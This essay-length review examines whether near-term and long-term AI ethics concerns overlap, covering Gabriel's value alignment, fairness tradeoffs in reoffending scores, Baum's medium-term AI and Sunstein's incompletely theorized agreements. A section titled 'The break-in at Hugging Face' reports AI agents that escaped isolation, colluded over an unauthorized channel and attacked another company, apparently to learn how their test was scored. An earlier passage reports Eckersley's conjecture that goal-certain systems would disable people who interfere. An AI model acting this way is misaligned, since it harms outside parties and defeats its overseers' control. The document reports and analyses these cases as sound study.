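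Sometimes the best solution is not to use machine learning at all, an option that research on building safer systems can easily overlook. Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer hospital in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on an adviser based on IBM's Watson. Because privacy laws kept patient records out of reach, the system learned from medical guidelines and published studies, and its advice was often too general to be useful. No doctor at the hospital ever trusted it enough to use it on actual patients. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not adapt when American regulators approved a new cancer drug in 2018 on the evidence of only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, but that can't be why the Houston project failed, since a medical journal had reported its end in 2017. Watson did better with genetic data, which is well structured and consistently recorded.

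The best reply is that people with different problems can still save each other work. Karvonen and Marks did not need to believe that hiring bias and the refusal of harmful requests are the same problem to use a tool from one on the other. Amodei and colleagues also never claimed that technical methods were enough. They wrote that good ways to limit side effects would not replace extensive testing or designers' careful thought about how each system might fail. This reply supports Krakovna's claim that some research is useful to both sides, but not Amodei's stronger claim that Bostrom's scenarios are the same problems in a more powerful system, because a shared tool is not evidence that two problems are the same.

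Raji and Dobbe's cases also suggest that lessons about how companies use safeguards may carry over to AGI better than any of the technical methods. Editing activations depends on how a particular kind of model works, and future systems may work differently. But managers tend to ignore a safeguard that has never been needed, whatever the technology. A company that builds AGI could install excellent monitoring and then, like Uber, rarely look at it. A regulator that learned from the Tempe crash to ask who reads the monitoring reports could ask an AGI company the same question, though the answer would be less reassuring if the system could control what went into the reports.

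## Value alignment as a shared question for moral philosophy and engineering

In his 2020 paper "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment", Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asked whose values AI systems should follow, given that people hold very different ones, and who has the right to decide. Better engineering won't settle disagreements of this kind, such as one between people at a hospital about what its software is for. These questions apply to a sentencing tool as well as to a superintelligence, so the paper could help bring together the near-term and long-term sides, although Gabriel did not write it to reconcile them.

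### How the technical and moral parts affect each other

Gabriel divided alignment into a technical question, how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative question, which values to build in. Some people hope that engineers can first learn how to build any set of values into a machine and that everyone else can decide later which set to use, a view Gabriel called the "simple thesis".

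He doubted this because the engineers' methods may favor some values over others. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This closely resembles act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Reinforcement learning fits less well with rights, which forbid some acts even when they would do more good in total. Suppose a medical system earns one point for each life it saves. It then has a reason to kill one patient whose organs would save five. Its designers could take away 10 points for each killing, but the system would still kill one patient to save 11.

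The normative part also limits what engineers can do alone. Some of them hope to avoid choosing values by having a system infer people's goals from their behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They would still have to decide whose behavior the system should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly. A system that learned from past hiring decisions might learn the employers' prejudices along with their judgment.

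Gabriel gives good reasons not to postpone the moral questions. His technical point may matter less for current language models, because developers can train them on written principles, and a principle about rights is as easy to write as one about happiness. But a model may not follow both principles equally well.

### What a system should be aligned with

Gabriel compared six possible targets for alignment. To see how they differ, suppose Tom has $300 and owes $900 in rent on Friday. He tells the AI assistant that manages his money to make sure he has $900 by then. He often bets on football to try to win money, and his sister has some savings.

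| Target | What the assistant might do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Borrow $600 at a ruinous interest rate, because Tom didn't rule it out | The system takes his words too literally |
| Intentions | Realize that he wants to keep his home, and ask the landlord for another week | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Bet the $300 on football, as he usually does | His behavior may reflect an addiction |
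| Informed preferences | Avoid betting, as he would if he understood the odds, but trick his sister into lending him the money, because he would still be willing to lie to her | Rational, well-informed people can want to do wrong |
| Interests | Get the money from his sister and close his betting accounts, whatever he wants | What is best for Tom may be unfair to his sister |
| Values | Ask his sister honestly and let her decide | People disagree about values |

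Gabriel preferred to align AI with values because moral principles can combine the other possible targets, such as a user's instructions and interests. For example, an assistant could follow a user's instructions within limits that protect the user and other people. In practice, it would have to follow somebody's beliefs about what is right, and those beliefs might be mistaken.

Gabriel and Ghazavi observed that technical alignment researchers had mostly imagined one person giving orders to one machine, while fairness researchers studied systems that affect many people. They called racial bias in parole and policing software "social value misalignment", and thought the two communities could learn from each other.

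Later writers applied these ideas to both near-term and long-term AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), co-written by Gabriel, lists bias in policing, health care and lending among real cases of misalignment. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) applies Gabriel's distinction between technical and normative problems to statistical measures of fairness, and argues that most work on these measures is utilitarian.

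Even copying good human behavior may not be enough to align an AI system. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies in which people did not always judge humans and AI systems by the same standard. Tom's sister might forgive a friend who exaggerated Tom's troubles to help him, but not a machine that did the same.

### Three ways to choose principles

Gabriel did not think that finding the true moral theory would solve the problem. Whoever found it could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and argument, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel turned instead to the political philosopher John Rawls, who had asked how people with different values could agree on fair principles for living together, and considered three ways to reach such agreement on principles for AI.

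One way to choose principles for AI is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Iason Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, some because they see them as a contract between citizens and the state, and some because they limit harm. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, such as violence, and give a system little guidance about what to do for people. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

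He also considered codes of AI ethics. Jobin and colleagues had reviewed 84 of them in 2019 and found five recurring principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents interpreted these principles differently. More documents came from private companies than from any other source, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concluded that it might be too early to speak of a consensus.

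Another way to choose principles for AI is to ask which ones people would pick behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel expected them to want safe AI and probably some human control over it. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain and those who lose from the technology. On a strong version of this view, AI would count as aligned only if it helped the world's worst-off people.

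The last is social choice, the combining of people's separate views into a collective decision. A system could add up everyone's preferences, but economists since Kenneth Arrow have proved that every consistent rule for combining individual rankings violates at least one mild condition that a reasonable rule should meet. Popular views can also be hard to defend. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare and found that people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of those with higher status. Debating principles and then voting on them could make the result more legitimate, but Gabriel left open who would vote and where.

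### A fairness measure that engineering cannot choose

Courts that use reoffending scores have to make a moral choice that looks technical. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 defendants each. In group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the tool flags 80 percent of the people who will reoffend (its recall), and 80 percent of the people it flags will reoffend (its precision).

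In group A, the tool correctly flags 40 people (80 percent of 50). They make up 80 percent of everyone it flags, so it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. The other 50 people in the group will not reoffend, so the false-positive rate is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. In group B, the tool correctly flags 16 people and wrongly flags 4. Since 80 people in that group will not reoffend, the false-positive rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 percent.

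Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such differences follow from the way the rates are linked. Let p be the share of a group that will reoffend, v the precision and r the recall. The tool correctly flags a share pr of the group. For every v correct flags it makes 1 − v wrong ones, so it wrongly flags a share pr(1 − v)/v. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share that will not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate:

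False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

When v and r are both 0.8, the last two terms multiply to 0.2. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their false-positive rates are 20 percent and 5 percent. So if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with equal precision and recall in both must have unequal false-positive rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

A court could insist on equal false-positive rates, but it would have to give up something else:

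- It could raise group B's rate to 20 percent while keeping recall at 80 percent. The tool would then wrongly flag 16 people in that group instead of 4, and its precision there would fall to 50 percent.
- It could lower group A's rate to 5 percent while keeping precision at 80 percent. Recall there would fall to 20 percent, so the tool would catch 10 of the 50 people who will reoffend instead of 40.
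- It could ask engineers for a better tool for group A. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent and a recall of 80 percent, precision there would be about 94 percent, so a flag would be stronger evidence against someone in group A than against someone in group B.

The dispute over the risk scores that ProPublica investigated was of this kind. ProPublica objected that the false-positive rates differed by race. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that black and white defendants scored as high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova found that both were right. In the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

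Engineers can calculate these tradeoffs, but someone has to decide how to weigh people whom the tool wrongly flags against victims of crimes it fails to predict. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one." The decision also depends on what a court does with the score. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more than such people in group B (12 months times the 15-point difference in false-positive rates). If a flag gets people help with housing or addiction, a wrong flag may do little harm.

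None of Gabriel's three ways to choose principles settles this case easily. ProPublica and Northpointe could both accept the principle of fairness, so agreeing on that word would only hide their disagreement. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be a defendant or a victim, would still have to compare an extra year in prison with, say, a burglary. If people voted, the larger group could protect itself. But all three would at least make people discuss the choice openly instead of leaving it to the company that writes the software.

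Brian Christian covered both this dispute and long-term safety in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), for which he interviewed many researchers. The book begins with systems that learn from data, including the reoffending scores, then turns to systems that learn from rewards and finally to attempts to teach machines human values. These subjects fit together well because in each a machine may learn something that people did not want. But they differ in who is unhappy with the result, since a tool that did exactly what Northpointe wanted could still be unfair by ProPublica's standard.

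### Conflicting principles and uncertain machines

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, drew on a similar conflict in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several principles most people find attractive cannot all be true. His simplest proof goes roughly as follows:

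1. Start with a population of very happy people. One principle holds that some population like this is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Make these people slightly happier, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Everyone already there is better off and the newcomers' lives are good, if only just, so the result is no worse.
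3. Make everyone equally well off, at a level slightly above the newcomers'. If there are enough newcomers, a principle that favors equality says that this is no worse either.
4. Make everyone slightly happier again, which is clearly better. The final population must therefore be better than the first. But everyone in it still has a life barely worth living, so the principle in the first step says that it can't be.

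Eckersley thought such conflicts mattered for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives, from software that allocates doctors' time to an AGI acting without its designers' input. He gave the conflict between fairness measures as another example. That conflict has a different source, since Chouldechova's result is arithmetic and needs no moral premises, but in both cases no design can satisfy everyone's principles at once. Learning values from people would not remove the conflict, because people's own judgments contain it.

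Eckersley proposed that high-stakes systems should not have an objective that ranks every outcome with certainty. A system could instead assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of Arrhenius's four principles, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one must be 25 percent or more. For a conflict among n principles, at least one probability must be 1/n or more. The system could act when one option was clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

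Eckersley also made two conjectures that connect this proposal to long-term safety. He suspected that a powerful system that was certain of an open-ended goal would almost always try to disable anyone who might interfere. He thought a system that was uncertain about its goals would leave others alone unless they threatened a wide range of goals. If he was right, the same uncertainty could lead a hospital's software to treat people more considerately and also reduce the danger from an AGI.

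He proved neither conjecture, and the second has an obvious problem. People who can switch a system off threaten almost every goal it might have, so even an uncertain system could have a reason to stop them. His proposal would also be little help to a court, because a judge who receives an undecided case still has to choose a sentence.

### Testing the veil of ignorance

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil of ignorance on people choosing principles for AI, running five online studies with a total of 2,508 participants. Gabriel was a co-author, and most of the team worked at DeepMind.

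Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really computer programs. Some players' fields had many trees and others had few. The participant chose a principle for the assistant, which was either to help the players with the worst fields or to harvest as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

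In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. The researchers then assigned fields again and asked people to choose once more. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have gained by switching. In the second study, 66 percent of these people kept their original principle if they had been in the veil group, compared with 30 percent if they had known their field from the start.

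These results suggest that the veil makes people choose more generously and stand by their choice afterward. But in the fifth study, the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no clear effect. That study had only 235 participants, so it may have missed a small effect. The wording may also have mattered, since the usual description of the generous option mentioned the "most disadvantaged" players. The participants all lived in the United Kingdom, had only two principles to choose from, and could earn a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50.

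It was also obvious in the game who was worst off. In the sentencing example, the worst-off person might be a defendant whom the tool wrongly flags or the victim of someone it misses, so a court can't decide which one to protect just by applying a principle of helping the worst-off.

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) addressed competing claims of this kind more directly. They argued that two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties. They also thought both rested on the wrong sort of justification. They proposed that AI follow principles that emerge from fair processes. On this view, an assistant could do everything Tom asked and still be misaligned if it gave no weight to his sister's claims.

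One difficulty is that some claims are stronger than others. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, takes up the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends using some randomness in decisions. If two patients needed one available bed and one patient's claim was three times as strong, a weighted lottery could give them chances of 75 and 25 percent. Software that always chose the stronger claim would give the other patient no chance.

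### Whether a shared question is common ground

Presentists and futurists can both ask whose values a system serves, but they may not find the question equally urgent. A futurist who fears losing control of AGI may say that the choice of values hardly matters until engineers can make such a system follow any values at all. Gabriel allowed for a "minimalist" form of alignment that avoids unsafe outcomes without trying to find the best values for everyone. A futurist who wants only that can leave most questions about fairness for later. But if engineers learned to control an AGI completely, whoever gave it orders would gain enormous power, and whose values it served would become an urgent question for both sides.

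The philosopher Travis LaCroix has proposed a definition of alignment problems that covers both near-term and long-term concerns. His book on value alignment, reviewed by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, defines these problems by their structure. They arise when people delegate tasks to AI systems. A court delegates risk assessment to software, and a company might one day delegate its research to an AGI. But the definition starts with whoever delegates the task, rather than with others it affects, such as a defendant whose risk is assessed.

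Critics of fair procedures also object that the procedures do not reduce developers' power. A company can still decide whether to consult the public, which options to offer and whether to accept the answer. The tree-harvesting studies did not examine this, because the researchers gave participants the power to choose. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that people might choose differently if one of the parties seemed to own the AI, and left that question for later research.

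Developers would also keep some power after agreeing to principles, because someone has to apply them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points to evidence that in many of the comparisons people make between two answers to train AI systems, the stated principles conflict or favor neither. For example, if a medical chatbot is supposed to be honest and also to avoid alarming patients, the workers who rate its answers about a bad test result have to decide which principle matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that current methods leave raters too much unexamined discretion, and warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process gives a false impression of ethical compliance.

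Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examined three leading methods: collecting opinions from large numbers of people, training on human ratings, and training on written principles. They concluded that none of these makes an AI system's answers politically legitimate when reasonable people disagree about the morality of the subject. This is a strong criticism of what companies do now, but a weaker one of Gabriel's proposal for public debate and voting, which requires more than surveying users.

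Rawls's principles of justice may not apply to private companies. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some scholars think they apply only to institutions with legal power to coerce people, while others include any institution that affects people's lives profoundly enough. On the narrower reading, the principles would bind a court that uses reoffending scores but not the company that sells them. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argued that AI systems in some important social roles must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. Someone would still have to enforce these requirements.

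The objection is therefore right about procedures that a company runs for itself and can ignore, but it is less persuasive when someone outside the company can enforce the result. A county that buys software to score people's risk of reoffending could write a fairness measure chosen by its residents into the contract, and refuse to pay if the software doesn't meet it. The public has no such contract with a company building AGI, so it would need a law to get the same control.

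Choosing principles for a system usually assumes that someone will build it. Gabriel and Ghazavi wanted technologists to consider early on whether to develop some technologies at all. Presentists who want to ban reoffending scores and futurists who want to stop work on AGI could both support a procedure that let people reject a technology. But a company that had already spent billions of dollars on a system would have a strong reason not to offer one.

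## Medium-term AI as a meeting point

Which AI systems get built depends largely on who makes the decisions and what they want. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson et al., 2019) focuses on these decision-makers. It considers how AI might affect society in the period between today's flawed software and any future superintelligence. Parson and colleagues thought researchers could learn more about these effects by studying the companies, governments and individuals that shape AI than by studying algorithms alone.

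### The gap that Parson and colleagues saw

Parson and colleagues observed that most writing on AI's effects dealt either with applications already on sale or with threats to human survival. Much less dealt with AI that could transform work, politics or government while people still mostly controlled it. Their abstract suggested that these medium-term effects might matter most, given how likely and large they were and how much people could still do about them. But they are hard to study, because the methods used for present harms and for superintelligence don't work well for them. Researchers can examine the records that present harms leave, and philosophers can reason about superintelligence by assuming a machine so capable that the politics around it hardly matters.

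Academic habits widen the gap between near-term and long-term concerns. *Artificial Intelligence’s Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, 2019) suggested that philosophers and technical AI researchers are comfortable with speculation and so tend toward long-term questions, while researchers in most other disciplines, where speculation is frowned on, stay with present data. The same paper describes a workshop discussion of navigation apps, which shows where medium-term concerns might begin. One driver who takes a shortcut down a side street bothers nobody, but an app that recommends it to thousands of drivers fills a residential neighborhood with traffic, although nobody chose that result. A system that ran all of a city's cars and signals would also have to decide who gets through first, which cities now settle with a few simple rules, such as right of way for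 ambulances.

Parson and colleagues used this kind of growth in scale to mark the start of the medium term. Near-term AI helps with or takes over a decision that someone already makes, such as a doctor's diagnosis. Medium-term AI would act on a scale that no single person or organization manages today. It might coordinate economic activity now left to markets, take over parts of government, or influence people far more effectively than advertisers and campaigners can. The medium term would end when AI began to direct itself.

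Baum thought both boundaries were debatable, because companies arguably already used AI on a large scale in 2020 and people might keep control of even the most advanced systems.

The paper's advice to study decision-makers has held up better than the boundaries it set. It pointed out that the leading companies could afford research with no immediate product and had to satisfy the ambitions of a few highly sought-after researchers. It also mentioned that one major AI enterprise was a nonprofit committed to benefiting society, and that the practical effect of this was not yet clear. But the paper is an introduction to a collection, and it lists possible effects without estimating how likely they are.

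### Six ways to divide the future

Baum wrote *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) hoping to give presentists and futurists something to work on together. He began by listing six ways to distinguish the near, medium and long term. In each, medium-term AI falls somewhere between the near-term and long-term descriptions below.

| Measure | Near-term AI | Long-term AI | Who tends to use it |
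|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Comes in an early range of years | Comes in a later range | Few people, though Etzioni used a 25-year limit |
| Feasibility | Possible already | Hardest to achieve | Presentists |
| Certainty | Developers clearly can build it | Most speculative | Presentists |
| Capability | Least capable | Most capable | Futurists |
| Impacts | Mildest | Most extreme | Futurists |
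| Urgency | Most urgent | Least urgent | Presentists |

Each side prefers the measures that support its case. Ng's remark about Mars concerned feasibility and certainty, while Calo's reference to "pressing challenges" in the very short term concerned urgency. Futurists like to quote Good, who in 1965 called an ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could control it. His claim concerned capability and impacts, so a presentist could agree with it and still see nothing useful to do.

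The same system can also fall in different periods depending on the measure. Baum's example is the B-52H bomber, which the United States built in the 1960s and plans to fly through the 2050s. If the Air Force installed present-day targeting software and never replaced it, that software would be near-term in feasibility but still in use long after Etzioni's 25 years. Such long use is plausible, since a 2016 report found that some American nuclear weapon systems still relied on 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s.

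Baum defined near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability. Near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to being built without a research breakthrough, long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI is everything else. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopted these definitions in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) and also defined the medium term only loosely.

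This is a reasonable description of how people talk, but it awkwardly implies that if a company found a clear path to human-level AI, that AI would be both near-term and long-term, and there would be no medium term.

### The hypothesis and the dead zone

Baum's medium-term AI hypothesis is that there is an intermediate period in which AI and the issues around it are important from both presentist and futurist perspectives. Presentists might care about this period because problems they already work on continue into it, and futurists might because people will design the first human-level AI then, under whatever political conditions exist at the time.

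Autonomous weapons show how medium-term AI could matter to both near-term and long-term concerns. In 2020, AI could not reliably tell an enemy soldier from a civilian. Medium-term AI might be able to, which would change the argument about whether armies should use such weapons. The weapons could also contribute to an arms race that makes states careless about more advanced AI.

The medium term could instead be what Baum called a "dead zone", a period too uncertain to interest presentists and too unimportant to interest futurists. He sketched presentist interest falling and futurist interest rising over time, both roughly exponentially, but said the shape of the curves had no particular basis.

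An example with invented numbers shows how the overlap between presentists' and futurists' interests can depend on when human-level AI arrives. Suppose presentists' interest starts at 100 and halves every 5 years, and they stop paying attention when it falls below 20. After t years their interest is 100 × 0.5^(t/5), which reaches 20 after about 11.6 years. Suppose futurists' interest is 100 when human-level AI arrives and halves for every 5 years before that. With the same cutoff, they care only about the 11.6 years before its arrival. If human-level AI is 15 years away, both groups care about the period from about year 3 to year 12. If it is 40 years away, neither cares about the period from about year 12 to year 28. In this example, the two periods overlap only if human-level AI is less than about 23 years away.

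Baum reached the same conclusion without numbers. He thought a long medium term would probably contain a larger dead zone, unless the technology and its problems changed very little in the meantime.

Baum also distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. The empirical version says that presentists and futurists find the medium term important, or would if they thought about it. The normative version says that they should, given their values. Baum said the empirical version mattered more for ending the dispute, but he argued mainly for the normative one and did not survey anyone. He therefore gave each side reasons to be interested but did not show that anyone would act on them.

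### Baum's four areas and what became of them

Baum found the strongest support for his hypothesis in governance institutions, because they tend to last. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it had after the Second World War, although many countries want reform. He hoped for similar durability from the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had proposed. Its early documents covered near-term subjects such as privacy and the future of work, but he thought it might take up AGI if people with long-term concerns got involved. The partnership started in June 2020, and in 2024 its members merged it with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It kept its name, but it had been independent for only four years, far short of the durability Baum hoped for.

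His findings on collective action were more doubtful. Each company may gain by cutting corners on safety even when all of them would be better off if nobody did. He considered three kinds of remedy:

- Governments could regulate. Baum thought states would refuse to give up enough sovereignty for a powerful global regulator, and that even a modest treaty would be difficult.
- Private owners could restrict access to something every developer needs. Software is easy to copy, but advanced chips come from a few large factories. The chipmakers would have little reason to act, because most of the benefit would go to other people.
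- Developers could organize themselves. Baum was encouraged that the Partnership on AI, a group that promotes ethical principles, had admitted the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu left in 2020.

Self-organization has had some success since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who by then ran the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same. These promises are weeks old and either company could back out, so Baum's verdict of "unclear" still seems right.

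On corporate development, Baum asked whether research toward AGI would also be profitable in the short term. If so, companies would have a strong financial reason to continue even when the public would be better off if they stopped. Baum left this open in 2020, but there is now much more evidence that it is profitable. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, reported OpenAI's revenue from models that it also uses in its research. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, said that its product Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. The computer scientist Yann LeCun denies that language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, this money is paying for something other than AGI, but the companies have the same incentive to continue.

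Baum also feared that AI companies would imitate the tobacco industry and pay supposedly independent groups to cast doubt on the dangers. This may have happened secretly, but the public behavior of the leading companies has been more mixed than he expected. Amodei and Altman both called for a slower pace, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

Baum was fairly optimistic about military use. Armed forces want weapons that work as intended, and a 2017 report for the American defense department treated the unreliability of modern AI as a possible obstacle to using it. But he thought this caution would depend on peace. When Larry Schuette of the Office of Naval Research was asked whether the United States would go on opposing autonomous weapons, he replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" He was referring to the attack on Pearl Harbor on December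 7, 1941, after which the country immediately dropped its opposition to unrestricted submarine warfare.

In 2020 Baum found some military funding for AGI research but no sign of a major strategic program. Governments have since become much more interested. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries had also agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents. This supports his prediction that national security officials would stay involved, but it is too soon to know whether their involvement will make anyone more careful.

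### Looking 5 to 15 years ahead

In a Cambridge essay published in the Trust & Technology Initiative's *Digital Future(s)* (2020), Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin proposed looking 5 to 15 years ahead. They called this period a "sweet spot" between the two halves of the Collingridge dilemma, far enough away to leave room for change and near enough to predict.

They wanted forecasts to draw on both AI researchers, who know what is technically plausible, and people from many other backgrounds, who know what might go wrong in their own fields. Existing methods tended to draw well on one group but badly on the other. A Cambridge project led by Whittlestone, described on the Trust & Technology Initiative's website, asked how AI short of human level might have "extreme and long-lasting impacts on society".

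### What had arrived by 2026

The research group METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's tasks do not give reliable results beyond 16 hours.

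An AI agent that can do a day's programming on its own would have looked medium-term to most people in 2020. Such agents are now ordinary business software. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

Whether these agents count as medium-term depends on the definition. They are far more capable than the AI of 2020, but most do work that an employee already did, so many are still near-term by Parson and colleagues' test of scale. Baum's test is harder to apply. If language models needed only more data and computing power to become such agents, the path was clear in 2020 and the agents were already near-term, though few people could have known it then.

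Influence over people, one of the effects Parson and colleagues listed, has also moved closer to the present. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Forecasts of human-level AI remain far apart. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming AGI arrives this century. Forecasters also revise their dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group behind AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, had pushed back its date for superintelligence.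 With the invented numbers above, the 2032 date leaves no dead zone, and even the 2050 date leaves a gap of less than a year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later.

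This was a present harm, because a real company suffered an intrusion. It was also the kind of failure that futurists had predicted, in which systems work together to pursue a score in ways their designers never wanted. It doesn't fit Parson and colleagues' boundary, since they expected AI to stay largely under human control until the medium term ended, and these agents escaped control for a few days without being superintelligent.

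People concerned with advanced AI clearly treated the incident as their concern. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published investigations alongside OpenAI's, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. There is less evidence about presentists. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, treating the break-in as a matter of present accountability. But his inquiry is little evidence of what researchers who study bias or labor think. They could reasonably see the incident as a security failure between two technology companies that harmed no defendants or job applicants. The incident therefore supports the normative version of Baum's hypothesis but leaves the empirical version unproven.

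### Calendar or capability

The calendar definition of the medium term has held up worst. Whittlestone and Avin's period ran from 2025 to 2035, so it has already begun. Restarting the count in 2026 gives 2031 to 2041, which includes the Metaculus forecast date for general AI. Present trends are also a poor guide that far ahead. Anthropic says that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, 15 doublings in five years would raise the length from 16 hours to about 524,000, or some 260 years of full-time work. That figure is no basis for planning, but nobody knows when the trend will slow.

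The two sides' concerns can still come together over shorter periods. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists jobs, public trust and whether AI will remain controllable together as uncertainties.

Capability is the more useful category, as long as the capabilities are specific. "Between today's AI and human level" is too vague, because the same system can be better than people at one task and worse at another. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

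A threshold for one capability avoids this problem and needs no date. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking ability, and it restricted access to the model's full abilities. Presentists can support such a limit because it helps protect hospitals and banks from attack, and futurists can support it because a system that can break into computers is harder to contain. But OpenAI wrote the threshold itself and decides when a model has reached it.

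## Agreeing on AI policy without agreeing on the reasons

If presentists and futurists supported the same limit on a model's hacking abilities for different reasons, they would have what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Stix and Maas based *Bridging the Gap* on this idea.

### Sunstein's idea and how it differs from Rawls's

Sunstein (1995) explained in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* how judges with different views of justice decide cases together. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, and say no more about general principles than the case requires. If they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

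One of his examples was *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision in which the US Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion. Judges might agree not to overrule it, some because they thought courts should respect precedent, others because they thought it protected women's equality or privacy. Something similar had happened in 1992, when five of the nine justices voted to keep the core of the right. Two thought *Roe* was correct. The other three said liberty and precedent together outweighed any reservations they had, and they let states regulate abortion more than before. The arrangement lasted until 2022, when a court with different members overruled both decisions.

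Sunstein thought such agreements helped keep societies stable and let people with different beliefs show each other respect. He extended the idea from courts to democratic discussion in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, lectures he gave at Harvard in 1994. The lectures open with John Stuart Mill's observation that people who disagree about the ultimate standard of right and wrong often agree about secondary goals.

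Rawls's overlapping consensus, which Gabriel considered as a way to choose principles for AI, is agreement on general principles. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, gives the example of Catholics and secular humanists who share principles of justice. Rawls (1989), in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, argued that a constitutional government needs this kind of agreement to keep the allegiance of people with many different moral views. People who share principles can apply them to new cases, whereas an incompletely theorized agreement may cover only one case, which makes it easier to reach but of little help in deciding the next.

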